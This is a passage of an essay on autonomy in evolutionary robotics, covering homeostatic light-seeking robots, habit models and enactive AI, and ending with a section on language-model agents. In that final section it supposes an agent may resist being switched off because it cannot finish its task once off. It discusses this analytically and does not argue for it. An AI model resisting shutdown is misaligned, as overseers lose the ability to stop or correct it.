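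Evolution had rewarded the robot for approaching any light that appeared alone, so Di Paolo and Iizuka consider its refusal to approach B very strong evidence that its own dynamics sustained the preference for A. They show that the surroundings alone did not determine the choice. But someone who prefers tea to coffee will usually drink coffee when there is no tea. The robot behaves more as if it had temporarily lost the ability to respond to B. Di Paolo and Iizuka themselves suggest that an agent in such a state may be "blind" to the alternative.

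They compare this persistence with a mistake infants make at 7 to 12 months. The infants look for a toy where they searched for it before, although they just saw someone hide it elsewhere. According to Iizuka and Di Paolo, Wood and Di Paolo used the same two-region mechanism to reproduce both the mistake and its disappearance with age.

The surroundings also affect how often the preference changes. When each new pair of lights appeared in the same position relative to the robot, the average fell from 1.16 changes per 100 presentations to 0.25, again over 100 runs. When the lights did not move at all for an equivalent length of time, the average fell to 0.039 over 1,000 runs, or 39 changes in total, so at least 961 runs had none.

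Di Paolo and Iizuka emphasise that the changes did not stop entirely, which they attribute to the interaction between the robot's internal dynamics and its surroundings. But the last figure means that, like the moth at the candle, the robot hardly ever left a light it had reached unless the experimenter took the light away.

### Committed and open modes

Iizuka and Di Paolo wanted to know how easily the robot could have acted differently on a given presentation, which its actual behaviour does not show. They saved the state of its network and body at several points in the run of 100 presentations. They then restarted it many times from each saved state, with the lights at the same distance but at different angles, and mapped which light it approached for each arrangement.

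At presentation 20, the robot went to light B for practically every arrangement of the lights. At presentation 50, it went to light A for all but a small group of them. Di Paolo and Iizuka call these modes committed. In the modes they call open, at presentations 25 and 95, the choice depended on where the lights were. The same change in the surroundings could therefore redirect the robot at one time and have no effect at another, as with the car horn.

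On the maps for the period around the change from B to A, and for a while afterwards, the robot went to each light in about half of the arrangements. Its commitment to A developed only later. In the run, however, it was already going to A consistently. The two findings are compatible because the maps include many arrangements that never occurred in the run. An even split on a map therefore does not mean that the robot was equally likely to go to either light on the next presentation.

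Di Paolo and Iizuka use these maps to derive a hypothesis about how preferences change. A switch can happen because the whole pattern of neural activity and movement becomes less stable, rather than because some internal variable reaches a particular value. A disturbance that would have had little effect earlier can then redirect the robot.

### Why "internal or external?" is the wrong question

Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that internal and external conditions together determine all behaviour, so asking whether the robot or its surroundings cause a given choice leads to confusion. Even when the robot is committed to A, it needs its sensors to steer towards A. When it is open, the state of its network still determines how a given arrangement of lights affects it.

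The maps measure how much the robot's choice varies with the position of the lights. They do not divide the choice into an internal and an external share. Similarly, one can ask how much the area of a rectangular floor would change if the floor were a metre longer, but it makes no sense to ask how much of the area is due to the length and how much to the width.

Di Paolo and Iizuka look for autonomy in the robot's alternation between committed and open modes, rather than in how much of its behaviour comes from inside. This alternation depends on the robot's own dynamics and on its history with the lights. They expect strongly autonomous systems to alternate in this way too, though perhaps less haphazardly. They measured openness only to changes in the surroundings, but suggest adding noise to the network or damaging parts of it to see whether similar modes appear.

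Iizuka and Di Paolo also say that nothing in the robot's controller sets new goals, although the robot as a whole does. They did not design such a part, but evolution can produce a switch that nobody designed, as it did in Blynel's maze robot. They do not report testing the four internal neurons for such a switch.

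## What the models lack, and what follows for claims that machines are autonomous

At the end of their paper, Di Paolo and Iizuka ask whether their robot is autonomous and answer "Not yet", even though no designed part of the controller sets the robot's goals.

### Arbitrary regions and a light that feeds nothing

Their first reason is that the designers fix the homeostatic regions. These ranges of firing rates have no special importance for the robot, and nothing it does can change them. Di Paolo and Iizuka would prefer regions that form through the robot's own history. One way might be to let connections change at different rates in different states, instead of switching plasticity on or off, so that stable regions can develop where change happens to be slow. They think that a robot that formed its own regions would in a sense be creating goals, whereas the present robot only switches between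 two goals that its designers supplied.

The robot's attraction to light is just as arbitrary. It approaches lights because selection rewarded doing so and tied each light to a region. The designers assigned the regions at random before evolution began, and the opposite assignment would presumably have worked as well. Di Paolo and Iizuka contrast this with the tighter link in organisms, where foraging supplies the metabolism that makes foraging possible.

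The trouble with the robot's link to light is that the robot's existence does not depend on it. A robot that finds no light keeps running, perhaps with changing connections, whereas a bacterium that finds no food starves. The link's evolved origin is not the trouble, since natural selection also made sugar matter to bacteria. But selection could not have put just any substance in sugar's place, because a bacterium needs something that yields energy when broken down.

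Very little of the robot is precarious, since its body, sensors, motors and pattern of wiring persist no matter what it does. An identity could form only in the combined patterns of neural activity and movement, if at all, and Di Paolo and Iizuka leave open whether that is possible in a system that does not build its own body. The answer matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to make an autonomous system out of software and motors, though it matters little for the use of robots as models.

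Di Paolo and Iizuka also did not know how much the robot's preferences depended on its plasticity. The simplest control would evolve networks with fixed connections and reward them only for reaching the lights. They predicted that these robots would mostly follow the arrangement of the lights and show little or no lasting preference. A second control would keep the connections fixed but still reward neurons for firing in the right region. They found its outcome harder to predict. They planned systematic comparisons of this kind.

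Freezing the evolved robot's connections does not show how a network evolved without plasticity would behave, because evolution had shaped that robot to work with plasticity. A network evolved without it might keep and change a preference in another way. If such networks also alternated between committed and open modes, the homeostatic mechanism would be only one way to produce this alternation, a possibility Di Paolo and Iizuka allow.

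### Making failure unstable

Homeostatic adaptation originally rewarded robots for keeping their neurons' firing rates in range when they succeeded, but not for letting the rates go out of range when they failed. A robot whose neurons stayed in range whatever happened could therefore score well and then fail to adapt to swapped vision.

In 2008 Iizuka and Di Paolo evolved controllers for a simple simulated vehicle, selecting them to be stable while it performed the desired behaviour and unstable otherwise. When the sensors receive nothing, as might happen if the vehicle strays too far from a light, a network typically settles into a constant state. If that state lies within the homeostatic regions, the network's connections do not change. In the extended model, plastic changes renewed the network's activity, which gave it a chance of finding a movement that worked. When Iizuka and Di Paolo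 altered the vehicle's body in ways it had never experienced, these controllers adapted much better than controllers selected only for stability during the desired behaviour.

A general worry about machines built on Ashby's principle is that they are passive, because they reorganise when something pushes them out of equilibrium and nothing otherwise leads them to do anything new. The extended network can become active without such a push, but only because the experimenters selected it for this ability. They also decided which behaviour counted as success.

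*Need is All You Need* (2022) makes the related complaint that earlier homeostatic systems, including Di Paolo and Iizuka's, were designed to keep arbitrary values within a set range, with "no obligatory link between external conditions and internal parameters". Di Paolo and Iizuka had said something similar about their own robot. Selecting for instability makes the link more reliable but not obligatory, since the same method could tie the same neurons to some other behaviour.

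Wood and Di Paolo's model of the infant search error uses the two regions differently. Piaget thought that infants look in the place where an object was hidden before because they do not yet understand that a hidden object continues to exist. A rival explanation is that reaching towards one place several times makes the infant more likely to reach there again. The model shows that the rival explanation could work, and it gives the robot's persistence with light A some connection with real behaviour, but the regions are still arbitrary.

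### Who decides what the robot is

In *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, Froese and Di Paolo (2008) find a problem in the method itself that better regions would not solve. (Autopoiesis is the self-production of a living cell.) An evolutionary algorithm compares individuals, so the experimenter must first decide what counts as one. Froese and Di Paolo regard the light-seeking robot and related models as a real advance on models that reproduce only functions, but in all of them the experimenter has fixed the agent's identity before the first generation.

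Froese and Di Paolo report that Alvaro Moreno and others in San Sebastián had drawn a harsher conclusion. Moreno's group argued that simulations are made of inert building blocks, so the designer must always put in more complexity than the system produces, whereas molecules are active in themselves and can combine into new forms of activity. The group therefore expected more from chemistry than from evolutionary robotics.

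Froese and Di Paolo accept this for metabolism, but follow Barandiaran and Moreno in suggesting that the nervous system could have its own autonomy. Metabolism builds and maintains the nervous system but interferes little with its local activity, so one could study the organisation of that activity separately. On this proposal, neural activity would have to maintain itself, and behaviour would have to help keep the whole web of activity stable, not just preserve one particular pattern.

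Froese and Di Paolo propose to stop calling the evolved thing an agent. Experimenters would instead use selection to improve a medium and its starting conditions, in the hope that an autonomous system forms there, and would check in each case whether one had. This applies to simulation the advice that Di Paolo and Iizuka gave designers, to prepare the conditions and let the system constitute itself. The model that Froese and Di Paolo built to try the idea did not meet all the criteria for constitutive autonomy. Selection also still requires a score, and it is hard to reward a medium for favouring autonomous systems without some way of measuring how close it has come to producing one.

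### Habits that keep themselves going

A robot without a metabolism could not starve, but it might still have habits, which it could lose by failing to practise them. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could be autonomous identities of a higher kind, beyond the organism itself. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, quote Di Paolo's earlier suggestion that we could give robots "the mechanisms for acquiring a way of life" instead of life.

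Egbert and Barandiaran compare their model to a path across a field. The more people walk along it, the less grass grows there, and the more people choose it. Their controller has no neurons. It keeps a record of the robot's past in the form of nodes,

$$N = \langle \mathbf{p}, \mathbf{v}, w \rangle,$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ is a combination of sensor and motor values that the robot once had, $\mathbf{v}$ is how those values were changing at that moment, and $w$ is a weight that helps to set the node's influence. When the robot comes near the same state again, the node pushes its motors to change as they did before. The weight declines steadily, but it recovers when the robot revisits states close to $\mathbf{p}$.

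In one experiment, they trained a robot with two light sensors and two motors. For the first 100 units of time, simple equations set target speeds for the left and right motors:

$$\chi_l = 1 - 1.5\,\sigma_l, \qquad \chi_r = 1 - 1.5\,\sigma_r.$$

Here $\sigma_l$ and $\sigma_r$ are the readings of the left and right sensors. With a light on the left, the readings might be 0.6 and 0.2, which gives speeds of 0.1 and 0.7. The right side moves faster, so the robot turns left, towards the light. To train another robot to avoid the light, they crossed the sensors over, so that the same readings turned it right.

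After training, the nodes alone controlled the robots, which kept approaching or avoiding the light as before. This lasted longer than the nodes from training could have stayed effective without reinforcement. The behaviour the nodes produced kept returning each robot to the states that restored the nodes.

This comes much closer to the 2007 definition of autonomy than the light-seeking robot does. If something prevents the robot from performing the habit, the nodes decay, and if the nodes decay, the habit stops. The oscillator and the network in the circle-catching agent do not depend on each other in this way. The habit also needs a body and surroundings that bring the robot back to the right states, so it is not wholly inside the controller.

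Habits can also form without a trainer. Egbert and Barandiaran filled a robot's controller with 5,000 nodes taken from random walks and released the robot from many starting points. It fell into repeated movements, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In one group, it circled the light along a square path with rounded corners. All of this robot's habits kept it near the light, but other randomly prepared robots had habits that kept them away.

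These results also show that light still has no value for the robot, since the controller sustains approaching light as readily as avoiding it. The rules by which nodes decay and recover are fixed, as are the robot's body and surroundings. When a habit dies out, the controller remains and can take up another. Egbert and Barandiaran add that a habit may harm the organism that has it, and they leave open whether one habit is enough for autonomy or many must regulate one another.

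In the long run, the trained robots settled into behaviour that showed no sign of changing, which is the compulsive persistence that Di Paolo and Iizuka wanted to escape. Some randomly prepared robots were exceptions. One turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until it reached states where other nodes took over. Restarting such a robot from saved states, as was done with the light-seeking robot, would show whether it becomes open to its surroundings before such a change or merely drifts from one habit into the next.

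### The hard problem of enactive AI

Froese and Ziemke turn these demands into two design principles in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (*Artificial Intelligence*, vol. 173, 2009). The first is that a system "must be capable of generating its own systemic identity", a requirement they call the hard problem of enactive AI. The second is that the system must be able to regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to what keeps it viable.

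Di Paolo and Iizuka think a system needs both an identity it produces for itself and a way to regulate its own viability. The identity gives the system a basic norm, since some events would destroy it. But this norm is all or nothing, so every event the system survives is equally good. To tell better from worse, the system must also detect whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of its viability, and act before it reaches them.

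The light-seeking robot falls short of the second principle as well as the first. Its plasticity rule does nothing while a neuron is inside a region, even when the firing rate is approaching the edge. The robot survives any firing rate, so there is no real limit further out for which the regions could serve as a safety margin. Froese and Ziemke put systems that regulate themselves around an externally set limit in a separate class, and say that these systems meet only a weak version of the second principle.

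Froese and Ziemke defend Ashby's approach against an older objection from David Kirsh, who argued that the same failure can call for different remedies in different situations, so detecting a failure is not enough to determine what to change. They answer that Ashby's random changes proved that adaptive behaviour does not need an equally intelligent mechanism. That is true, but it does not show that random change is practical in a large system. The light-seeking robot has ten neurons and so 100 connections, counting those from each neuron to itself. Even if each connection could take only two strengths, there would be $2^{100}$ settings, or about $10^{30}$. The robot's plasticity rule avoids a blind search, but it helps only where evolution has linked the regions to successful behaviour, so Kirsh's objection still applies to problems that evolution did not prepare the robot for.

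Bourgine and Stewart, whom Froese and Ziemke criticise, reject the demand for a self-produced identity. They define a system as cognitive if its sensations trigger actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint. Their example is a robot that keeps moving about on a table without falling off, which counts as cognitive even though it doesn't produce itself.

Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could just as well require the robot to stay on one half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing made no difference to it. This objection works against constraints that exist only because the experimenter set them. It is weaker against the edge of the table, because a fall could break the robot whether or not anyone had made a rule about it. The robot still lacks any activity by which it keeps itself intact in the first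 place. The two sides disagree about whether cognition requires such activity, and the table example does not settle the question.

### Agents built on language models

Di Paolo and Iizuka wrote long before anyone built agents from language models, but one can apply their definition to such agents. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result so that the model can choose again. The agent may continue for hours without supervision. This is behavioural autonomy, and it is fine to call it autonomy if the sense is clear.

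A typical agent does not have strong autonomy. Its model is a stored file of learned numbers, which does not decay when the program stops and does not need the program to maintain it. Froese and Ziemke point out that a robot is the same system whether it is on or off, whereas a living being that stops operating is no longer a living being. The running program does end when someone stops it, but until then the hardware and its operators keep it going. People can also count the model, one running copy of it, or that copy with its notes and tools as the agent, whichever is convenient, so the agent is a system by convention, like the circle-catcher with its oscillator.

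Some agents write their own lists of goals, and a developer could add a second model that proposes a new goal whenever the list is empty. This self-instructing agent would be far more capable, but the same objection would apply. Froese and Ziemke criticise a related design, in which extra modules monitor a program for trouble and adjust it. In their view, this moves the problem of brittleness to the modules. However, they grant that the design sometimes makes a system more robust, and the homeostatic neurons they prefer also follow a rule that somebody supplied.

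None of this rules out strongly autonomous software. An agent that earned money and paid for its own computing would resemble the foraging Turing machine, because its activity and its supply of computing would depend on each other, though its file would still exist after the agent stopped running. Froese and Ziemke describe enactivists as divided over whether a computational model of a constitutively autonomous system could itself be constitutively autonomous.

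Lacking strong autonomy does not limit what a machine can do. For Di Paolo and Iizuka, a fully designed system lacks it however well it performs. A bacterium is autonomous in their sense and a chess program is not, even though only the program can play chess. Froese and Ziemke similarly hold that models without constitutive autonomy can capture the functional side of behaviour, though not its meaning for the system itself.

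Di Paolo and Iizuka expect self-regulation to help a system act sensibly when nobody can say in advance how many kinds of situation it will meet. Language models already move between programming, translation and medical questions without producing an identity of their own, so at least this much flexibility does not require one. An enactivist can reply that the answers mean nothing to the model. That may be right, but the answers would still be just as useful or harmful.

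Danger, too, depends on what a system does and what it can affect. A machine can pursue a harmful goal that somebody else gave it, or a harmless goal in a way that nobody wanted, much as the landmark robots did by always going left. An agent with no identity to preserve may still resist being switched off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. The light-seeking robot kept searching for light A after A had vanished, although it had nothing at stake.

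Since such machines have no goals of their own, whatever they do can be traced back to people, which may help to decide who is responsible. The machines can still be dangerous, as the people responsible may have failed to foresee their behaviour and may be unable to stop it. Strong autonomy would add a further risk, because designers who let a system form its own goals cannot guarantee in advance what those goals will be.
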